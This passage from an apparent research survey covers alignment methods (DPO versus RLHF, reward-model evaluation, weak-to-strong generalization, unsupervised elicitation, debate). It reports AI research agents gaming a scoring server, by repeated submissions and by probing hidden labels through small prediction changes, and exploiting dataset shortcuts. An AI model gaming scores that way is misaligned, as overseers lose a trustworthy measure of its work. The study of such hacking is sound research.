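It did help to keep the data close to what the starting model would write, for instance by taking at least one answer in each pair from that model. This resembles the first stage of online training. As the model changes, a fixed dataset contains fewer of the answers the model now tends to give, whereas online training keeps correcting its current answers.

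### When more data cannot fix DPO

The 2023 derivation assumes that the language model can represent any set of probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can happen when it can't. The paper's example has a best, a middle and a worst answer, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable number θ. The model gives these answers probabilities proportional to e^−θ, e^θ and 1, so it cannot make the best answer more likely without making the middle one less likely relative to the worst.

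The labels follow the Bradley-Terry rule and are unlimited, but nearly all of them compare the same two answers. With β = 1, the approximate results are as follows.

| Training | Probability of best, middle, worst | Average true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 0 |
| DPO, mostly middle against worst | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.85 | 0.27 |
| DPO, mostly best against middle | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 2.20 | 0.08 |
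| DPO, mostly best against worst | 0.87, 0.02, 0.12 | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| RLHF with the exact reward | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 2.42 | 0.27 |

In the second row, DPO correctly learns that the middle answer beats the worst one. This model can express that only by making the best answer less likely, so the true reward falls below its starting value. RLHF moves equally far from the starting model but in the right direction. Its reward model can learn all three scores from the few remaining comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds the best compromise the language model can express.

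A real language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible answers, so the assumption fails there too. The example doesn't show how much harm this does in practice. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO as a remedy. It gives every answer in the data an extra parameter to absorb the part of the reward that the model can't express, and constrains these extra parameters so that they should not change which model RLHF would choose. After training on a general preference dataset, a model with 8 billion parameters answered 39.3% of the questions in the MMLU-Pro knowledge test correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, compared with 25.4% before training.

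*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) likewise proves that the two methods optimize different objectives when a condition implicit in the derivation fails. In simulations with a known reward, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) selected pairs for labelling to learn the most about the reward differences that matter for the final policy. At every labelling budget, the shortfall from the best policy was 4% to 44% smaller than with one existing way of choosing pairs and 58% to 61% smaller than with another.

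### The winner depends on which model is too weak

RLHF also has a weakness, since its reward model may be unable to represent the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out which method performs better in each case, given unlimited data and perfect optimization. They score a policy by its average true reward minus a penalty for its KL divergence.

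| | Reward model can represent the planted reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the best policy** | Tie | DPO is at least as good |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

Shi and colleagues then tested this with a planted reward, an existing reward model for harmlessness built on GPT-2-large. They gave RLHF the planted reward itself as a strong reward model, and trained only the last part of the network to get a weak one. They froze the first half of the language model's layers to weaken it. RLHF beat online DPO when only the language model was weak, but lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model in that case. All the experiments used one small model, with three random seeds per experiment.

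Even the tie in the first cell held only for some rewards. When Shi and colleagues multiplied the planted reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, online DPO fell further behind RLHF as the scale grew. Their theory predicts this, because the online DPO loss approximates the true objective less closely when rewards are large. The scale of a planted reward can therefore affect which method wins.

In theory, RLHF does better than DPO when data is limited. RLHF's reward model only has to score finished answers, while DPO has to set the probability of each word, which depends on the reward of everything the starting model might write next. DPO's target can therefore be complicated even when the reward is simple. In a two-word task where only k of d features affect the reward, the error of a suitable reward model shrinks like (k log d)/n with n labels, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. Ignoring constants,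 if 50 of 1,000 features matter, DPO would need about three times as many labels to reach the same error.

Shi and colleagues attribute the 2023 results to a weak reward model, because PPO's reward model was trained for only three passes through the data. That may explain why PPO lost to DPO when it used a learned reward, but not why it also lost when it used the classifier's own scores. Poor tuning of PPO more plausibly explains the second loss. Shi and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues, in which RLHF beat DPO when its reward signal was good.

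DPO's lead over PPO in the film-review test has therefore not held up as a general ranking. Online training's advantage over offline training has broader support, since it appeared on four datasets and at several model sizes, though it was small or absent in some chat experiments. However, Shi and colleagues proved that when the language model is too weak to represent the best policy, fresh samples may not close DPO's gap to RLHF, even with a sophisticated way of choosing them. The most consistent finding is that the true score rises and then falls, which happened with both online and offline training on all four of Tang and colleagues' datasets.

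### Does an accurate reward model produce a good policy?

If RLHF does well only with a good reward model, developers need to be able to identify one before they pay for training. They usually measure the model's accuracy on held-out preference labels. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy.

They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Any of the ten can serve as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, so ten training runs give 90 gold–proxy pairs. They then optimized a language model against each reward model using best-of-n sampling or PPO.

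What they want to predict is policy regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best one within the same KL divergence:

regret = (best gold score − policy's gold score) / (best gold score − worst gold score).

All three scores are averages over prompts. If the best possible score is 2, the worst is −1 and the policy gets 1.5, its regret is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Nobody can compute the best and worst scores for a real language model, so Wen and colleagues use a substitute that they call the normalised drop ratio:

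(gold score after training on the proxy − starting score) / (gold score after training on the gold model − starting score).

Despite the name, a higher value means less regret. If training on the gold model raises the score from 0 to 2 and training on the proxy raises it to 1.5, the ratio is 0.75.

Accuracy predicted this ratio only moderately well. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures rank the proxy reward models identically, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of different quality. These correlations may overstate how well accuracy predicts the ratio in general, because the ten reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong. Reward models with different architectures or training data could differ in ways that accuracy captures less well.

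The composition of the test set also mattered:

- **Prompts.** Accuracy was less informative when the test prompts differed from those used to judge the policy. With PPO, rewording more of the test prompts steadily weakened the correlation. For mathematics, the correlation between accuracy and PPO's results was just 0.15 even though both used mathematics prompts.
- **Quality of the answers.** For PPO, the most useful test pairs set a top answer against a middling one. For best-of-n, they set a middling answer against a poor one. This makes sense if PPO pushes the policy further, towards answers where only the ranking at the top matters.
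- **Answers per prompt.** Ranking five answers instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to as much as 0.68 for best-of-n and 0.69 for PPO. But more answers require more comparisons, and for the same number of comparisons PPO gained no significant advantage.

Which model had written the test answers mattered less than how good they were.

If a proxy's only fault were independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine how much of the gain in proxy score the policy also achieves in true score. That share would be half at 75% accuracy and about nine tenths at 90%. Some of Wen and colleagues' proxies clearly departed from this relationship. Under heavy best-of-n optimization, the true score hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another, although the proxies' accuracies were similar.

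*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that accuracy can mislead for another reason. A reward model that scores three answers 0.02, 0.01 and 0 may rank them perfectly, but the differences are so small that reinforcement learning improves the policy very slowly. A less accurate reward model with more spread-out scores can produce a better policy in the same time. The spread depends on which answers the starting model tends to write, so the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

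### Working backwards from the trained model

A planted reward can also test a method that tries to find out what reward shaped a finished model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use the identity behind DPO for this purpose. If RLHF has worked as intended, the log ratio between the trained model and the starting model equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. Their method needs only samples from the two models:

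1. For each prompt, take one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model.
2. Train a separate network to score the five answers so that the trained model's answer gets the highest score.
3. Use the scores as an estimate of the reward.

The network can tell the answers apart only by learning what became more likely during training, so with enough data its scores approach the log ratio.

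To check the estimates, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters against five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and the true reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 and averaged about 0.86. The 0.89 in the paper's abstract is the best of the five. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs, and the top tenth of answers under each overlapped by about 90%.

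A high correlation doesn't guarantee that training on the recovered reward would reproduce the original trained model, so Beigi and colleagues also trained a new model on it. In one comparison, the starting model had a true reward of 2.15, the new model 4.41, and the original trained model 4.55, so the new model achieved 94% of the original's improvement. DPO, with the original trained model's answers as the preferred ones, did slightly better at 4.52. But the recovered reward is a separate network, which is easier to analyze than DPO's log ratios.

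Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward's score into contributions from many separate features and looked for features that scored unusually high in answers known to exploit the reward. In a test with a gold reward, a model trained on an imperfect proxy reached a gold score of 3.52. Further training that penalized the suspicious features raised this to 4.38 and reduced the gap between proxy and gold scores from 1.86 to 0.41. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so someone must already know what it looks like. The five main tests were also relatively simple, because a single known reward caused the whole difference between the two models. A commercial assistant usually goes through several kinds of training, so the recovered reward would mix their effects.

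## Training on weak labels while the true labels are withheld

In the comparisons of training methods, the labels came from the planted target, so a model that learned the labels well also learned the target. People who supervise an advanced AI system may be unable to provide such labels, because they can't always tell a good answer from a bad one. Tests that withhold the true labels recreate this problem and measure how close the supervised model comes to the performance it could have reached with them.

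### Between the novice and the expert

Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for such tests, called sandwiching, in 2021. It needs a model that is better at some task than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably, without help from experts or reference works. Experts then judge the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both research papers and a lot of nonsense, and clinicians then grade the advice.

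*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) divides this work into two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting their approach until they are satisfied with the model. In the outer loop, the experts reveal whether the non-experts were right to be satisfied, and the researchers revise the technique and start again. The goal is a technique that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because nobody could run the outer loop for a model that surpasses every expert.

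Their own experiment was a simplified version. A file of correct answers took the place of the experts, and the participants could chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, but not retrain it. One group answered 100 exam questions from MMLU, many of them on specialized subjects. The other answered 100 questions from QuALITY about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

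| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four participants with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants did better than the model because they learned when to doubt it. They mostly trusted its facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option in a fresh conversation and looked for contradictions.

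They were worse at knowing when they were right. With the model's help on the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, and 81% of those answers were correct. A supervisor without the answer file would have accepted the remaining answers in that group, about 16 wrong ones, with complete confidence.

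The participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no real supervisor could, but their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. A bigger concern is that Bowman and colleagues dropped two of the ten participants because they had outperformed the model without its help. A sandwiching experiment requires supervisors who know less than the model, but as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, dropping the strongest people also makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless.

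### A small model as the supervisor

Experiments with people are slow, which is one attraction of using a small language model as the supervisor, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* did. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares three accuracies: the small model's own (weak), that of the large model, or student, after training on the small model's labels (weak-to-strong), and that of the same large model after training on true labels (strong ceiling). In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*,

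PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the three accuracies are 60%, 75% and 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as true ones. The ratio is sensitive to chance when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the supervisor reaches 88% and the ceiling is 90%, a lucky gain of one percentage point also gives a PGR of 0.5.

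A student can beat its supervisor because of what it learned in pretraining. A large model trained on millions of reviews can probably already tell praise from complaint, so the labels only have to show that this is the task. But the student also learns to copy the supervisor's errors. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it would reproduce all of them, and the PGR would be zero.

The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

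| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even across very large gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 0.4 across small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Further pretraining on the answers, without the preferences |

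The confidence method adds a term to the loss that reinforces the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For chess, the small model trained a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next larger model. This suited chess because plain training on weak labels worked well when the supervisor and student were close in size and badly when they were far apart. The same method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task.

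The preference task matters most for RLHF, since it amounts to training a reward model, and it had the worst results. Further pretraining on the answers added 0.1 to 0.2 to the PGR. Combining this with stopping training at the best point raised the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that point required the true labels. When the gap between the weak model and the student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the weak labels once, much as the gold score does in overoptimization. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also warns against training the student for too long, and finds that the quality of the weak model limits how well the student can do.

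The design may make the problem look easier than it will be with human supervisors, for two reasons. First, a future model trained on vast amounts of human text will be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may copy human errors more readily than these students copied a small model's errors. Larger students in these experiments copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Second, the pretraining data probably contained human answers to many similar questions, but nobody will have written down answers that are beyond human ability. It is somewhat reassuring that, in an image experiment, a student pretrained only on unlabelled pictures still did much better than its supervisor, the older network AlexNet.

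### Nine agents and a hidden answer file

A task with a single automatic score suits automated research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes using AI agents to search for better methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (0.5 billion parameters), and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion). Each task was a choice between two labels and had a second test set that was harder or came from a different source.

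| Task | Training and first test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat answers people prefer | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Whether a solution to a maths problem is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 |
| Whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

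Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, eliciting answers from the student without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace, which contained none of the true labels, and they shared findings and code through a forum. An agent sent its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The best PGR was 0.97, after a total of 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000. This isn't an equal comparison with the two people, who had less time and were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones.

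Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. When Wen and colleagues left out these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and progressed more slowly. Even without the directions, the agents reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study.

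Some of the methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples about which the supervisor was most confident, then on everything at a lower learning rate, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the weak labels before training on them:

1. Ask the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several prompts and both orders, and turn its preferences into a probability.
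2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, for instance when its confidence is low or the student disagrees with it.
3. Combine the two by Bayes' rule into a corrected label.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, then use its new predictions to repeat the correction. Do this twice.

Suppose the student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, the probability that A is better is (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.61. The corrected label therefore favours A.

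Agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the maths data, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the supervisor. The programs in the coding data came from several language models, and an agent worked out which programs came from the same model and which models were more often right. Agents also ran the programs against tests to see whether they worked.

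Agents could also exploit the scoring server because it accepted any number of submissions. They could retrain with many random seeds and keep the luckiest result, or deduce individual hidden labels by making small changes to their predictions and checking how the score changed. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours, because agents with a looser limit budgeted their submissions more carefully. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the cheating entries, but no researcher had predicted these hacks.

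Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such shortcuts, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. They had also expected the second test sets to expose methods that relied on quirks of the training data. But the shortcuts in maths and coding also worked on those sets, presumably because they contained the same patterns as the training data. They therefore had the agents develop their methods on the chat data, where hacking was harder. Even there, the agents could tune their methods against the test set because they could have them scored on it without limit, and 0.97 is the best score from many attempts.

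### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude

Wen and colleagues then used the maths and coding data as a fresh test of two of the agents' best ideas from the chat task. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgment before training, which was much weaker for code than for maths.

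These results are better evidence for the ideas than the original 0.97, because methods developed on chat data can't have been built around shortcuts in maths or code. They still involve the same two small models. The researchers also tested one idea in conditions closer to real use, applying it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between helpful chat answers. The best version gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which is within the noise.

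According to the full study, this trial used the agents' label-correction method, which had scored a PGR of 0.78. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but several of their other methods scored higher, so the trial did not test the method behind the headline figure.

The researchers blame the first step of the correction. On the production data, the base model's preference between the two answers was too weak to overrule many labels. In the example above, if the student had given A a chance of 52% instead of 70%, Bayes' rule would have given A a probability of 42%, and the supervisor's choice of B would have stood. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they only asked it to choose A or B in a single word and did not try letting it reason first.

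This explanation fits the mechanism, but nobody has yet tested it by repeating the trial with a better way of asking. A null result for one idea on one dataset is also weak evidence that such methods can't work in production. It does support the researchers' more modest conclusion that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a follow-up study, made the scoring harder to game. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to correct ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, without a weak supervisor. The agents had the names of the benchmarks used to score them but not the test examples, and they submitted a trained model instead of predictions. A second program checked their code for violations before each run.

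The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so an agent gained nothing by fitting one benchmark and ignoring another. For example, if a method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero.

For every fault, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents did not know about. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. In an early trial on a production model, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and it came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. Because these agents were improving scores on known faults, the result is little evidence of whether a student can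 outperform a weak supervisor, though it looks more encouraging than the trial with Sonnet 4. Anthropic also cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in the real world, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### No labels, or only easy ones

In some applications, there may not be even a weak supervisor worth learning from. One option is to train a model on easy questions with known answers and hope that it applies the same standard to hard ones. Another, called unsupervised elicitation, is to use no labels and look for signs of what the model treats as true. Both approaches had done well on standard datasets, but Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that those datasets were too convenient and built harder ones for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised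 Elicitation*. They kept the true labels of the hard examples for scoring and gave the methods only unlabelled hard examples, labelled easy ones and a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

Several of the methods train a linear probe, which is a simple formula that reads a truth score from the numbers inside the network. For each claim, the experimenters run the model on two versions of a prompt, one that ends by answering that the claim is true and one that ends by answering that it is false. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a probe that treats the two as opposites. If p₁ is the probability it gives to the first answer being correct and p₂ the probability for the second, the loss for the claim is

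(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. A probe that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of only 0.0025. But neither term depends on whether the claim is true, so a probe that detects whether some character in the prompt agrees with the claim can have the same low loss. Which probe the search finds depends on which feature is more prominent in the network.

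The first challenge was therefore a conspicuous false cue. The task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem from the GSM8K dataset. The experimenters added a cue to one solution at random, so the cue had no connection with the right answer. When the cue was a character who agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, it fell by less than 5 points when the cue was extra punctuation, and by less than 2 when it was a change of tense.

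Naturally occurring cues did more damage. One dataset labels political statements for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When prompted for accuracy, nearly every method gave answers that matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. The exceptions combined many probes, each based on a different one of the directions along which the model's internal states varied most. Combining probes did not solve the problem on a dataset of online comments, where most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness even when prompted for sexual explicitness.

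The second challenge was an unbalanced training set. Someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples, and can't know the proportion without labels. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on sets of computer command sequences that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They measured how often a safe sequence got a better score than a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method that used this training data exceeded 0.75.

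A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, because the imbalance could not affect it, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Imbalance was not always harmful, though. On the maths problems, two unsupervised probes did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong than when half were right, which surprised the researchers. The probes did significantly worse when every solution was right.

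For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, which have no correct answer. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low truth scores and put the value judgments in the middle. They measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths, where 50% means the method was equally confident about both. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that separated correct from incorrect solutions well. In a shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they explain that one method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, while some probes had simply learned to tell maths from politics.

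Combining many probes, or adding easy labelled examples to the unsupervised loss, helped in some cases, but no technique reliably handled any of the three challenges. The experiments did not include weak-to-strong training or any other method that retrains the whole model. The mixture of school maths and politics is artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, so the third result may partly reflect how different the two kinds of text are.

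The results overstate how well the unsupervised probes work without labels. These probes separate claims into two groups but don't identify which group is true. The experimenters chose whichever reading scored better on the true labels, which a real user could not do. They also took the probes' input from the layer of the network where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems, and finding that layer required labels too.

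Without labels, a user can check whether a probe's answers are confident and consistent with one another, but CCS already selects for these properties, and a probe that tracks a character's opinion or a statement's politics can have both. A good score on an ordinary benchmark wouldn't show that the probe tracks the truth either, because the benchmark may lack the cue that misleads the probe in use. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A probe that had learned to detect a suspicious tone instead would miss every offender that wrote politely, and investigators would have no list of real offences to check its results against.

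## Debate before a judge who lacks the answer

A supervisor who can't tell whether an answer is right may do better after hearing the case against it. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, is based on this idea. Two models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge (a person or a weaker model) decides which is right. Training rewards each model for convincing the judge. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, the models should learn to win by defending the truth.

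### Two advocates or one

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. This consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge doesn't know which. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) established this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both consultancy and RLHF, a person has to assess what an expert says without hearing anyone contradict it, but a consultant with the wrong answer misleads the judge on purpose.

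The planted target is the correct answer. It plays no part in deciding who wins a debate, because the judge does that. The experimenters use it afterwards to decide whether the judge was right. Michael and colleagues asked judges for a probability and scored them by

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds).

A judge who assigns 80% probability to the right answer loses 0.32 points, and one who assigns 80% to the wrong answer loses 2.32, so judges do best by reporting their real confidence. Extra rounds carry a penalty because debaters with unlimited time could quote all the evidence. Judges learned the correct answer after each question, as in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues.

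### Stories that the judge cannot read

The 19 people in this experiment, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. They argued about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Bowman and colleagues had used. Only the debaters could read the story. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters. Up to 250 of these, about 1% of an average story, could be quotation, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference disappeared.

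Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a gain with model debaters on the same kind of question:

| How the judge decided | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 48% | 60% |
| After a consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| After a debate | 76% | 88% |

They also made the debaters more persuasive with best-of-n sampling, in which another model picked the most convincing of up to 32 arguments. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer, and consultants more when they were defending the wrong one. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, since training would also push models towards whatever convinces the judge.

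In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the judge's only handicap is not having read the story, and a well-chosen quote can remove it. They tested arguments and quotes separately. Judges did worst when they saw arguments without verified quotes, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily, and best when they saw quotes without arguments. On balance, the arguing helped the wrong side, and the benefit came from two opponents each having a reason to find the passages that mattered. Khan and colleagues accept that their results hold only where debaters can show verified evidence, since otherwise a debater could make up a different story.

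The task still required some judgment. Michael and colleagues, for instance, left out questions that one or two sentences of the story could settle. But a person supervising a very capable system may have all the relevant information and still be unable to see what follows from it, and hiding the text from the judge doesn't recreate that problem.

### When nothing is hidden

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates between copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 on nine sets of two-choice questions. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

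Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all kinds of question. Compared with a judge that answered without any help, the results were much less clear:

| Judge | Debate against no help, article hidden | Debate against no help, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
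| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The two middle rows are the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and the judge in the last row was as capable as the debaters. Judges who could read the hidden article still did better than judges who only heard a debate about it.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a model that argues for the answer it chose itself, as an assistant normally would. On the text questions with nothing hidden, it chose the right answer 84% of the time. In a consultancy, judges were about as likely to be convinced when its answer was wrong as when it was right, so training a model on their verdicts could reinforce the mistakes it already makes. In a debate, judges caught many more of its mistakes but also rejected a few more of its correct answers.

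### What judge accuracy misses

This experiment also shows that a judge's accuracy depends partly on how often the model is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give an extreme case in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. If the model chooses correctly 90% of the time, the judge is also right 90% of the time, but it provides no oversight because it would believe a lie just as readily.

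They propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Their agent score difference is

ASD = log p₁ − log p₂.

p₁ is the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p₂ is the probability that the judge assigns to the false answer after a model has argued for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the difference ln p₁ − ln p₂ is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

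With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the consultant is honest and 0.4 when it is not. The average is 0.60 if consultants are honest half the time and 0.76 if they are honest 90% of the time. The judge looks better in the second case even though the oversight is the same, while the agent score difference stays at 0.29. In a debate where identical models speak at the same time, both runs produce the same transcript, so the agent score difference gives the same information as the judge's accuracy. It adds information when researchers compare debate with procedures that have one speaker or none.

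Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models arguing, some of them with a calculator. On a version of the score based on squared errors, with a maximum of 2, debate scored about 1.4, the unaided judge 1.24, and consultancy only 0.28 to 0.37. Consultancy is therefore a very easy baseline to beat, at least with this judge. Debate's lead over the unaided judge is much smaller, and when the debaters spoke at the same time, it amounted to raising the judge's average probability for the correct answer from about 81% to 85% or 86%. The measure also relies on the uncertain assumption that current models told to lie do so as well as a model that had learned to deceive.

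### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate works in some settings and not in others. The tasks are 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and no information in them is hidden from the judge. A model proposes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison is consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its own solution without a critic. This baseline is fairer than the usual one because no model has to defend an answer it would otherwise reject.

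They scored the verdicts with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of the correct or incorrect solutions that the judge identifies. If 70% of the solutions are correct and a judge accepts every solution, its accuracy is 70% but its macro-F1 is 0.41.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself: consultancy, debate |
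|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Two conditions separated these pairings from the other two. The critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge had to treat the critic's objections as claims to check. In the last two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge or slightly worse, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

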